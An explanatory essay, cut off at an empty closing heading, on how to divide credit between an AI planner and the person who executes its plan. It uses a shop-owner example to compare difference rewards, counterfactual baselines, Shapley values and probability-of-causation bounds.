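# Dividing credit between AI planners and the people who carry out their plans

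## One outcome from an AI's plan and a person's work

Credit assignment, an old problem in computing, is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to a shared result. A chess program makes dozens of moves in a game but has only the final win or loss to improve its play from. The same problem arises when an AI system writes a plan and a person carries it out.

In a hypothetical example, a shop owner asks an AI system how to sell more. Its plan is to sell flour and cooking oil as a bundle, text the customers who have stopped coming, mark down slow stock, and open an hour earlier. The owner makes up the bundles, texts only the customers she knows by name, marks the stock down by less than the plan advised, and keeps her usual hours. The next month, her profit rises from $1,000 to $1,200. The AI system is the planner, which outputs a plan, recommendation or instruction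 but does not itself act on the world. The owner is the executor, the person who carries out, adapts or ignores the plan. Keeping her usual hours was an override, a decision to depart from the plan. The problem is to work out how much of the extra $200 is due to the planner and how much to the owner. Some of it may be due to neither, for example if a nearby rival shop closed that month.

Arrangements like this are already a business. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in early February 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) hire people for tasks such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. The company's *Hire humans for any task* counts more than 787,000 profiles, but this figure doesn't show how many jobs have been completed. The company's own account in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* mentions live deployments, including an AI-managed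 laundromat. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), however, describes a reporter who earned nothing.

### Two origins

Methods for assigning credit come from two lines of work, one of which is reinforcement learning, a way of training software. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that the actions that brought high rewards become more likely. A team of programs often gets a single reward, and according to the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this makes credit hard to assign because the number doesn't show what each program contributed. A program that did nothing useful gets the same reward as the one that did the job, and so learns to keep doing nothing useful.

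*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives an early example in which each software agent picks a night to go out. The naive scheme splits each night's total reward equally among the agents that attended. A better scheme subtracts a term that cancels much of the other agents' effect on the reward, so each agent's reward depends mostly on its own choice.

Language models have brought the problem back on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that browse the web or write code for 10 to 100 turns or more before receiving any reward. If a method scores only the whole run, a wrong step at turn three gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, most of them on ways to divide the final score among steps, messages or agents.

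The other line of work explains what a finished model has done. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application, and the applicant wants to know how much her income, debts and payment record each lowered her score. An analyst can replace her income with an average one, run the model again and see how much the score changes, then do the same for her debts. The "team" here is a set of inputs. The two lines of work share some mathematics, including the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. Both are also made easier because whoever divides the credit can often rerun the computation with one piece changed.

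### Compared with what?

Running it again with one piece changed is a way to find out what would have happened if one party had acted differently and all else had stayed the same, which is called a counterfactual. Crediting the planner with part of the $200 means claiming that the owner would have earned less with a different plan, so the credit depends on which other plan is used for comparison. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, held that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of a woman who took two aspirins for a headache. She might otherwise have taken none, or three, or two paracetamol tablets, or lain down with a wet towel on her head. The question about the aspirin has no precise answer until someone picks one of these alternatives.

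For the shop, that choice is the reference plan, the substitute used to measure the planner's contribution. If the alternative was to carry on as before, and nothing else changed that month, the AI's plan was worth $200. If the owner would otherwise have run her own holiday discount and reached $1,150, the AI's plan was worth $50. Both figures are correct for their respective reference plans. Measuring the owner's contribution also requires a substitute, called a reference executor, who might be an average shopkeeper following the same AI plan in the same shop.

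Contributions measured by such comparisons need not add up to the whole. If the owner would never have thought of the bundles, and a careless shopkeeper would have made nothing from them, then removing either the planner or the owner removes the whole gain. Each therefore contributed all of it, and their contributions add up to twice the gain. Dawid and colleagues describe the same thing in a smoker who lived for years beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and polluted air can both have caused the disease, and the probabilities that they did can add up to more than one. Formulas that divide credit into shares must account for this overlap, and they do so in different ways.

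Evidence from many cases may not show what caused the outcome in one. Dawid and colleagues imagine a large trial in which 30 of every 100 people recovered from a headache with aspirin and 12 of every 100 recovered without it. Before Ann takes aspirin for her own headache, she can learn from the trial that it improves her chances. If the headache then goes away, she can't learn from the trial whether the aspirin cured it, because some of the people who recovered with aspirin would have recovered anyway, and nothing identifies which ones.

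Ann's question before the tablets is about average credit, which is a contribution measured over many cases, while her question afterwards is about single-case credit, which is a contribution to one outcome that has already happened. An experiment that offers AI advice to some businesses and not to others, as one in Kenya did, measures average credit. The owner with her $200 is asking about single-case credit. Holland warned that when an effect varies widely between people, even a carefully measured average may be irrelevant to a particular person.

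### What the credit is for

How much of this matters depends on what the credit will be used for. A developer who wants to improve the planner has the lightest requirements in one respect, because the score only has to rank plans correctly. If every plan's score is $50 too high, the best plan still ranks first. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in teams of language-model agents. Some methods value an agent by removing it and measuring what the team loses. This shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written at that point by the same amount, so the messages stay in the same order.

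Random errors do little harm to training because they tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but systematic errors remain. For example, if the planner sends its most ambitious plans to shops on busy streets, the extra customers will make those plans look better than they are, and more data of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Dividing credit is harder when the result is used to pay or blame the parties. The owner and the company that sells the planner care about this shop and this month, and if they are splitting money, the shares have to add up to the total. The $50 error that was harmless in a ranking now costs someone $50.

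Blame depends on more than contribution, because the party that made the larger difference is not always at fault. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that earlier methods can assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. Their own method compares an action with a reference action and then considers what each party ought to have known. They apply it to an AI system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a human reviewer. Suppose the system decides a case alone and gets it wrong, but asking the reviewer would have changed nothing because the reviewer would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility to the AI system and to whoever designed the rule for passing cases on, because by their standard the system should always allow for the chance that a human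 could help. This is a judgment about duties, which measuring contributions could not have produced. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper on human-AI collaboration, similarly argues that tracing who influenced what leaves open who is responsible when a judgment that AI helped to shape does harm.

Deciding whether to use the planner again is in some ways the easiest of the three, since nobody has to divide anything. Like Ann before she took the aspirin, the owner is choosing between two options. She needs to know what similar shopkeepers earn with and without the planner, and whether the difference covers the fee. The reference plan still matters, because "without the planner" should mean whatever she would do instead. The shopkeepers' experience matters too, because a planner that helps experienced shopkeepers may be useless to a beginner who cannot tell which of its suggestions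 to ignore.

### Resetting software, and people

With software, researchers can test all these comparisons directly. Chen and colleagues work with teams of language-model agents that communicate only by adding messages to a shared record. To measure the value of one message, they return the team to the moment before it, substitute an alternative, let the remaining agents finish, and score the result. They repeat this a few times because the agents' replies vary by chance, then compare the average score with the averages for other alternatives at the same point.

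Their smallest team resembles the shop, with one agent writing a plan and a second writing the solution. With four reruns for each alternative plan, the method's ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking built from 16 reruns, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the highest result the method could be expected to reach. A model trained on the same runs to predict the scores without any reruns reached 0.29. The comparison covers only one small team of programs, but the difference is a reason for caution in the shop, which can predict scores but cannot rerun the work.

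The method requires that everything affecting what happens next either be in the record or be a matter of chance that the rerun can draw again. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when other factors, which they call hidden state, affect what happens. For a shop owner, nearly everything relevant is hidden state. Her mood, her savings, what her sister told her about the last discount and how tired she is by Friday all affect the result, and none of it is in the chat log.

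No one can put her back to the first of the month either. Holland explained the obstacle by comparing a light switch with a fourth grader. A person can flick the switch, see the light come on, flick it back, and feel confident of having seen both outcomes. Two assumptions justify that confidence. Temporal stability means that the response does not depend on when the test takes place, and causal transience means that the earlier test leaves nothing behind that alters the later one. Neither is plausible for a child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course, and the school cannot give her the same year again with the old one.

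The owner is in the child's position. If she tries a second plan the following month, she still remembers the first. She has learned how to price a bundle, and some of the customers she texted have started coming back. Her earnings that month come from both plans and from her slightly improved skills. Standard credit methods don't account for these changes. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) lists their usual assumptions as an environment that stays the same during the task, a fixed set of agents and a stable reward. If the owner hires her cousin halfway through the month, she breaks the second assumption as well as the first.

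She also interprets the plan. She took "Text the customers who have stopped coming" to mean the ones whose names she knew. Another owner would have texted every number in the book, and a small change of wording might have led to a third action. Unlike a light switch, she may also react to being scored. If she learns that the software company's fee depends on how much of the profit its plan earned, she has a reason to depart from the plan and claim the result as her own. If she expects a failure to count against her, following the plan to the letter is safer, even where she knows better.

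The planner's side of the counterfactual is easy to produce, because the AI system can write twenty other plans for the same shop in a few minutes and a developer can read every one. But nobody observes which parts of those plans the owner would have dropped or misread, or how well she would have carried out the rest. Zhang's definition of credit requires specifying both the reference action and how the run continues after it. In a software team, the other agents are there to continue the run, but in the shop, the continuation would be a month of the owner's work that never happened.

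A fuller record would not necessarily help. Zhang constructs two imaginary worlds that produce the same histories, actions and outcomes, although the action raises the chance of success in one and lowers it in the other. Unless someone can rerun the case or defend some further assumption, even a complete file of the owner's chats and accounts may not show whether the plan made or lost her money.

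## How difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and Shapley values divide credit

A numerical example makes the formulas for dividing credit easier to follow. Suppose someone had overcome these obstacles and knew the shop's success rate for each pairing of a plan with an executor. A month counts as a success if profit rises by at least $200, and a pairing's success rate is the share of many such months that would succeed. The reference plan is the owner's own holiday discount, and the reference executor is an average shopkeeper working in the same shop. The rates below are invented.

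| | Average shopkeeper (reference executor) | The owner (actual executor) |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday discount (reference plan) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| AI plan | 0.30 | 0.80 |

With both references in place the success rate is 0.20, and with the AI plan and the owner it is 0.80. The gain of 0.60 is what the two parties have to divide. Giving the AI plan to an average shopkeeper adds 0.10 to the starting rate. Putting the owner to work on the holiday discount adds 0.20. The other 0.30 appears only when this plan and this owner come together, and it is called the interaction:

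interaction = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.30

It might arise because the owner knows which customers have drifted away but has little use for that knowledge until somebody suggests texting them. The rates are averages over many months, so any credit calculated from them is also an average. In practice, someone would also have to estimate all four rates, usually by experiment.

### The difference reward

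The difference reward goes back to work at NASA in the late 1990s. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, wanted to train large groups of software agents, for example to run constellations of communication satellites, with little or no central control. They paid each agent according to the difference it made to the group:

difference reward = team's outcome − team's outcome with this member's behaviour set to a fixed default

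They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

In the shop, replacing the AI plan with the holiday discount while keeping the owner lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.40, so the planner's difference reward is 0.40. Replacing the owner with an average shopkeeper while keeping the AI plan lowers it from 0.80 to 0.30, so her reward is 0.50. The two rewards add up to 0.90, although the gain was only 0.60. The extra 0.30 is the interaction between the plan and the owner. Replacing either one removes it, so it is counted in both rewards.

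Businesses run into the same overlap in their accounts. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) describe a firm that buys a part from abroad. From one quarter to the next, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price in foreign currency from 1 to 12, and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so the bill goes from 4 to 90. Going back to the old quantity alone would save 18, the old price alone 82.5, and the old exchange rate alone 30. These savings add up to 130.5, but the bill rose by only 86. If the firm used them to divide blame between the manufacturing department, which decides the quantity, and the procurement department, which negotiates the price, it would blame the two departments for more than the whole increase.

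The surplus does no harm in training software, because the subtracted term does not depend on what the member actually did. Anything that raises a member's difference reward therefore raises the team's outcome too. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this holds whatever default the designer picks. Suppose the AI system has another plan, with which the owner would succeed 60 percent of the time. With the holiday discount as the default, the AI system's reward is 0.40 for the original plan and 0.20 for the new one. With a default that succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.50. The original plan's reward is 0.20 higher in both cases.

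An equal split lacks this property. In the version of the bar problem that Wolpert and colleagues tested, agents choose a night to attend, and a night with y visitors is worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest at six visitors. A seventh visitor lowers the night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. An equal split still gives that visitor 0.31, and so a reason to keep coming, while the difference reward is −0.03.

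The original method changes one agent's behaviour on paper and leaves the recorded behaviour of all the others alone, which does not suit a planner and an executor. In the shop, removing the planner would leave the owner making up bundles from a plan she never received. Wolpert and colleagues thought it a great strength to keep the others' behaviour fixed, because nobody has to work out how the group would have behaved without the agent, and the altered history need not even be possible. Their guarantee that agents pursuing this reward also serve the group applies when agents rewarded separately do not affect one another's later behaviour, but a plan is written to affect someone's later behaviour.

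For this reason, the four-cell table holds the person fixed and lets her actions vary. The 0.40 is the owner's success rate when she works from the holiday discount in whatever way she would choose. The term subtracted from the planner's reward still does not depend on the AI plan, so the reward still ranks plans correctly. But the term is no longer convenient to calculate, because someone has to know how the owner would have behaved.

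The default was also a free choice. In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults for the bar: staying at home, attending every night, and an average of what agents typically do. No agent can take the average action, which means going to the bar a little on every night, but using it in the subtracted term still trained agents better than using staying at home.

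### The counterfactual baseline

The "aristocrat utility", which Wolpert and Tumer named in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, subtracts the average outcome over all the actions the member might have taken, rather than the outcome of a single default action. The best-known modern version is COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a method for training teams of software agents. Its inventors tested it on combat in the video game StarCraft.

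Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had two complaints about difference rewards. Someone has to choose a default action, which is hard in many applications, and someone usually has to run an extra simulation for every agent to see what the default would have led to. COMA avoids both with a critic, a neural network that learns from experience to predict the team's total future reward from the current situation and everyone's actions. Training then takes four steps for each agent. The critic predicts the reward for what the team actually did. It makes the same prediction for every other action the agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions unchanged. The method averages these predictions, giving each action the probability with which the agent would have chosen it. It then subtracts this average, the counterfactual baseline,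 from the prediction for the actual action. The result is called the advantage:

A = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′) × Q(s, u with u′ in place of the agent's own action)

Here s is the situation, u is the set of everyone's actions, Q is the critic's prediction, and π(u′) is the probability that the agent would choose action u′. The sum runs over all the agent's possible actions, including the one it took.

Suppose the shop's planner was equally likely to send the AI plan in the table, with a success rate of 0.80, or the other AI plan, with 0.60. The baseline is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70, so the advantage is 0.10 for the plan it sent and −0.10 for the other. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely. Foerster and colleagues show that subtracting the baseline does not bias the training, because the baseline is the same whichever plan the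 planner picks.

The same property makes the advantage a poor basis for payment. The plan with the negative score would still have raised the owner's success rate from 0.40 to 0.60. It scores below zero because this planner usually does better, and the formula does not include the owner's holiday discount. The score also depends on how often the planner sends each plan. If it sent the better plan nine times in ten, the baseline would be 0.78 and the better plan's advantage only 0.02. If it always sent the better plan, the advantage would be zero, even though the owner would succeed twice as often as she would on her own.

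Averaging over every possible action works in a game with a short list of moves. Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, points out that it fails for a car, whose steering angle can take any value in a range. A program can sample some angles instead, but the critic's predictions are unreliable for angles the car has rarely tried. Huang therefore goes back to a default action, drawn from the agent's own past actions. Written plans have the same problem on a larger scale, because for most plans nobody has a record of what an owner would achieve with them.

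### The Shapley value

Neither the difference reward nor the advantage has to add up to anything. For dividing a total, the usual choice is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the players join a group one at a time, in random order. Each player's value is the amount that player adds on arrival, averaged over all the possible orders:

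Shapley value of i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(those before i, together with i) − v(those before i)]

In this formula, v is the outcome a group achieves, n is the number of players, and the sum runs over all n! orders in which the players can arrive. With two players there are only two orders. Until a player arrives, its reference takes its place.

| Order | Planner adds | Owner adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then owner | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
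| Owner, then planner | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The shares add up to 0.60 because the amounts added in each order sum to the whole gain. For the firm with the foreign part, the same averaging over six orders gives 8.6 for the quantity, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate. These sum to 86, the amount by which the bill rose.

The case for this particular average rests on a set of rules, or axioms, that seem reasonable for dividing a gain:

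- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never makes any difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the gain is the sum of two separate gains, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four, and the two-party case shows why. Subtracting the starting rate of 0.20 from every cell leaves a table that is the sum of three simpler ones. In the first, the planner adds 0.10 whoever the executor is. The owner makes no difference there, so she gets nothing by the null player rule, and the planner gets the full 0.10 by efficiency. In the second, the owner adds 0.20 whatever the plan, so she gets all of it by the same reasoning. In the third, 0.30 appears only if both are present. The two parties are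 interchangeable there, so each gets 0.15 by symmetry. By additivity, each party's credit is the sum of its shares in the three tables, which is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 for the planner and 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 for the owner.

The Shapley value therefore always splits a two-party interaction in half. The planner and the owner would still get 0.15 each if the plan had taken the AI system four seconds and the work had taken the owner 200 hours, or if she had spent ten years getting to know her customers.

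People question additivity more often than the other axioms. In their Harvard lecture notes, *Feature Attribution*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) find symmetry and the null player rule easy to defend but think that a rule for dividing gains could be reasonable without additivity. Sun and Sundararajan defend additivity as practical, because if a business consists of independent processes whose results add up, an accountant can work out the shares for each process separately. For the shop, additivity means that the owner's share of the year's profit is the sum of her shares of the monthly profits, so neither side can gain by arguing over the length of the accounting period.

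One of Shapley's own examples closely resembles a planner and an executor who can achieve nothing without each other. One person has a left glove and another has a right glove. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove for nothing, so each person's share is 50 cents. If a third person joins with another left glove, the person with the right glove gets about 67 cents and the two with left gloves get about 17 cents each. The value of a contribution falls when someone else could have made it. If two AI systems could each have supplied an equally good plan, and an owner without a plan earned nothing, including both systems in the calculation would cut each one's share from a half to a sixth.

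Shapley values take much more computation as teams grow, since ten players can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) used them to train teams of software agents, working with a random sample of the possible groups. They preferred Shapley values to COMA because COMA changes one agent's action at a time and so treats each agent as an independent unit. In the four-cell table, changing one action at a time leaves out the rate with both references in place. The two difference rewards use only 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30, so they would be the same if that rate were 0.05 instead of 0.20, although there would then be 0.75 to divide instead of 0.60.

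### Removing a party or replacing it

The Shapley value became much more widely known through explainability. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a method that treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the gain. Acharya and de Raaij describe a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For someone who is 50, married and works 13 hours a week, the Shapley values show how much each of these facts raised or lowered the prediction from a starting point that uses no information about the person. The values add up to the difference between the starting point and the prediction.

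The model still needs a number for hours worked after an analyst "removes" them. Acharya and de Raaij list three substitutes: a fixed baseline value, the value for a random person in the data, or the value for a random person who matches this one on all the remaining facts. Matching avoids absurd combinations of facts, but the data may not contain a match. The three methods produce different Shapley values, and researchers still disagree about when to use each.

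The same choice comes up with people. In the four-cell table, the average shopkeeper replaces the owner. Suppose instead that "no executor" means nobody does the work. The two rates in the left column then fall to zero, while the owner's rates stay at 0.40 and 0.80. The planner now adds nothing when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its share is 0.20. The owner adds 0.40 when she comes first and 0.80 when she comes second, so her share is 0.60.

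| What the references stand for | Total to divide | Planner | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday discount; average shopkeeper | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Holiday discount; nobody | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No plan, so no success; nobody | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The owner's share nearly doubles between the first row and the second, although her work and the shop are the same. This is because replacing her with an average shopkeeper measures only her skill, while removing her also measures the value of having anybody do the work at all. In the last row, neither party can achieve anything without the other, as with the gloves, so they split the total equally. That would be a strange way to treat an owner who had run a shop for years before she heard of the AI system, but it might suit a marketplace job where the AI agent had the idea and nobody would otherwise have done the work.

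Choosing the owner's stand-in from people who received the same plan can introduce a subtler error. Suppose the AI system sends its bundle plan mostly to experienced shopkeepers. The average shopkeeper would succeed with it 30 percent of the time, but those who receive it succeed 50 percent of the time. If an analyst uses the recipients as stand-ins for the owner, the 0.30 in the table becomes 0.50. The planner's Shapley value then rises from 0.25 to 0.35 and the owner's falls from 0.35 to 0.25, so the planner gets 0.10 of credit that is due to the recipients' experience.

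Reinforcement learning faces a similar choice when the players are the successive actions of a single agent. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) list three alternatives against which an action can be compared. Comparison with a random action shows how much better the agent did than chance, and comparison with an action from a fixed reference policy shows how much it improved on that policy. Comparison with an action from the agent's own policy, which they use in training, shows whether the choice mattered relative to what the agent usually does. For the planner, these alternatives would correspond to a random plan, the owner's holiday discount and the planner's usual output. The comparison with its usual output is the most useful to a developer trying to improve the planner.

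### Fixing the order

The Shapley value gives equal weight to both orders, but a plan comes before the work. Several explainability methods use this kind of causal knowledge. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom, as Li and colleagues note in their review of such methods. Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which can keep all the orders but treat absent players differently, by calculating what would follow if someone set the present players' values by hand.

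Setting a plan by hand does not make a shopkeeper more experienced, so the causal version avoids the error of crediting the planner for other people's experience. It still counts the plan's effects on what the owner does. Suppose the owner's rise from 0.40 to 0.80 comes entirely from making up bundles, which she would never have done without the plan, and let the players be the plan and the bundling. If "no bundles" is always used when bundling is left out, the plan makes no difference by itself, and the bundling gets the whole 0.40. In the causal version, setting the plan and leaving the bundling decision open leads to bundling, because that is how this owner responds, so the plan and the bundling get 0.20 each. If the plan also has to come before the bundling, the plan gets all 0.40 and the bundling gets nothing.

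In the four-cell table, putting the planner first has the opposite effect. The planner gets 0.10 and the owner 0.50, because the planner is credited only for what its plan achieves in average hands and the owner then gets all the credit for the interaction. The results differ because a plan gets credit for bringing about the owner's action when that action is the player, but when the player is the owner herself, her stand-in is an average shopkeeper who can do little with the plan. Going first can also be an advantage in the four-cell table if the parties overlap instead of complementing each other. If the AI plan and the owner could each reach a rate of 0.60 without the other and only 0.80 together, a planner that came first would get 0.40 and the owner 0.20.

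The argument for putting the planner first is that the owner adapts to the plan, which was finished before she started and so cannot adapt to her. A symmetrical formula ignores this one-way influence. There is also a practical argument in some settings, such as when a company has already bought a planner and is deciding whom to hire to carry out its plans. The company needs to know what this owner adds compared with an average worker, which is 0.50, and has no use for a figure that averages in the case without the planner.

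The order in the formula is an order of comparisons and need not match the order of events. "Owner first" means making an ordinary comparison between the owner and the average shopkeeper when both work from the holiday discount. The order of events is also open to dispute. The plan came before the month's work, but the owner was running the shop long before she subscribed to the AI system. From her point of view, the planner came second and added 0.40 to what she could already do.

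The order also has a large effect on credit. The planner's share is 0.10 in one order and 0.40 in the other, because the order determines which side gets all the credit for the interaction. In the glove example, the person who came first would get nothing and the person who came second would get the full dollar, although their gloves are equally useful.

Looking for a division that both sides would accept rather than walk away doesn't help either. Game theorists call such a division stable, or in the core, if no player or group of players could do better without the rest. If walking away means working with the reference partner, the planner would gain 0.10 and the owner 0.20, so any division of the 0.60 that gives the planner between 0.10 and 0.40 is stable. Both fixed orders and the Shapley value fall within that range, so stability doesn't rule out any of them.

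### Whether an interaction has a true division

Some critics think that all these formulas attempt something impossible. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this case in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974) against attempts to divide a person's traits between genes and environment. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, it is fair to count the bricks each one laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each of them built.

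Lewontin criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a population among several sources. Its results depend on the population. If every shopkeeper in a town were equally skilled, skill would explain none of the differences between their shops' results, and differences between plans might explain nearly all of them. Skill could still have contributed to every shop's success.

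The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), separated two questions: how much difference a cause made, if any, and how much of the result it contributed. When two forces push an object in the same direction, the second question has an answer, because each force contributes its own part of the push whether or not the other is present. When causes interact, the second question may have no answer. In the shop, success would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.40 without the AI plan and to 0.30 without the owner's particular skill. On this view, no further fact settles who produced the interaction of 0.30, so the Shapley value's equal split of it cannot be based on one.

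Even the size of an interaction, and so the amount of credit in dispute, depends on how one measures it. Suppose the rate for the AI plan and the owner together had been 0.60. Subtraction would give an interaction of 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.10. Ratios would give no interaction, because the AI plan multiplies the starting rate by 1.5, the owner multiplies it by 2, and together they multiply it by 3, as two independent effects would.

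The usual reply is that a rule for dividing credit can be good without uncovering a fact about who caused what. Business partners who agree to split profits equally do not believe that each of them caused exactly half. They want a rule that divides the whole profit, treats them alike and is settled before they know how the year will turn out. Shapley likewise presented his value as an "unbiased measure" of what a player can expect to add to a randomly formed group, not as a measurement of causes. He compared it with the different division that a competitive market would produce. In the glove example, a competitive market would pay nothing to the side with too many gloves, while the Shapley value gives that side something for its bargaining power.

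According to this reply, the choice of rule depends on the purpose. A developer ranking plans and an owner deciding whether to keep the planner can both leave the interaction undivided. It has to be assigned only when people are dividing a fixed sum, and the parties can then accept or reject the axioms and the choice of references as terms of the division. Even if they accept these terms, a fee tied to the resulting shares also changes how hard each side tries, and economists have proved theorems about that problem.

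The reply works as long as nobody later mistakes the agreed rule for a measurement. If the owner and the software company sign a contract based on the Shapley value, the planner's share is 0.25 out of 0.60, or about 42 percent. The company can invoice for 42 percent of the gain, but it would be wrong to advertise that its AI system caused 42 percent of the improvement. Under a contract with a fixed order, the same four rates would have given 17 or 67 percent, depending on the order.

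## What can be inferred about a person who cannot be rerun

The success rates in the four-cell table were assumed. A researcher can measure them without rerunning anybody, because each rate is an average that can come from different people. The researcher could recruit 400 owners with about the same experience as this one and randomly assign 200 to use the AI plan and 200 to use their own holiday discount. If 160 succeed with the AI plan and 80 with the discount, the rates in the owner's column are 0.80 and 0.40. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as savings and stamina. Repeating the experiment with average shopkeepers would provide the rates for the other column.

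Difference rewards and Shapley values are sums, differences and averages of these four rates, so both can be calculated from the trial. The credit then belongs to owners like her, not to her in particular. The executor's share is also harder to measure than the planner's, because a researcher can randomly assign plans but not ten years of experience. To compare the two columns fairly, the researcher would have to randomly assign shops to experienced owners and average shopkeepers. Otherwise the columns may differ because good owners tend to have good locations.

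Averages can even show how advice affects mistakes that nobody can observe individually. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must deposit cash bail or can go free without a deposit. At randomly chosen hearings, the judge saw a computed risk score and a recommendation. If the judge demands cash from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble without bail, nobody can observe the mistake, because that person was never released without bail. But random assignment makes the proportion of such people the same with and without the score. If the judge releases a larger share of them without bail in one group, the judge must be wrongly demanding cash from a smaller share in that group. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in mistakes between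 the groups without knowing which decisions were mistaken.

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases when she saw it and in 69.9 percent when she did not, but her decisions were not significantly more accurate when she saw it. The algorithm never decided a case by itself, so the trial gives only a range for how well it would perform alone.

### Between 50 and 75 percent

Suppose one of the owners in the trial received the AI plan and succeeded. Whether she needed the plan depends on how she would have done without it in the same month, which no one can observe. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out how much a trial can still show. It defines the "probability of necessity" as the chance that an owner who used the plan and succeeded would have failed without it.

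Each owner in the trial would succeed with either plan, only with the AI plan, only with her own, or with neither. Out of 100 owners, 80 would succeed with the AI plan and 40 with their own, but many mixtures of these four types produce those totals. The table gives the two extremes.

| Type of owner | Fewest who need the AI plan | Most who need the AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with either plan | 40 | 20 |
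| Succeeds only with the AI plan | 40 | 60 |
| Succeeds only with her own plan | 0 | 20 |
| Fails with both | 20 | 0 |

The lower end comes from making the two sets of successes overlap as much as possible. At most 40 owners can succeed with their own plan, so at most 40 of the 80 AI-plan successes would have happened anyway. The other 40 needed the AI plan, and 40 out of 80 is 50 percent. The upper end comes from making the overlap as small as possible. Only 60 owners fail with their own plan, so no more than 60 of the 80 can have needed the AI plan, which is 75 percent. As a formula, with p for the success rate under the AI plan and q for the rate under the owner's own plan:

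max(0, p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

Enrolling a million owners would not narrow this range. A larger trial would measure the 0.80 and the 0.40 more precisely, but both columns of the table already match those rates exactly. To tell the columns apart, someone would have to see the same owner's month under both plans. Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, so no analysis of the same two rates can narrow them without a further assumption.

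The width of the range depends on the rates. In the aspirin trial that Dawid and colleagues imagined, 30 percent recovered with the tablet and 12 percent without it. For someone who took the tablet in that trial and recovered, the chance that she needed it is between 60 and 100 percent. Courts have often held a party responsible when exposure to a hazard more than doubles the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious in the absence of other biases, because when the risk doubles, the chance that the exposure caused the harm is at least 50 percent and may be higher.

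The same arithmetic applies to the owner's skill. With the same plan, owners like her succeed at a rate of 0.80 and average shopkeepers at 0.30. If shops had been assigned at random, these rates would put the chance that a success needed her skill between 62.5 and 87.5 percent. The two lower bounds, 50 percent for the plan and 62.5 percent for her skill, add up to 112.5 percent, so some successes must have needed both, and the probabilities cannot serve as shares of a payment.

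### Data of a different kind

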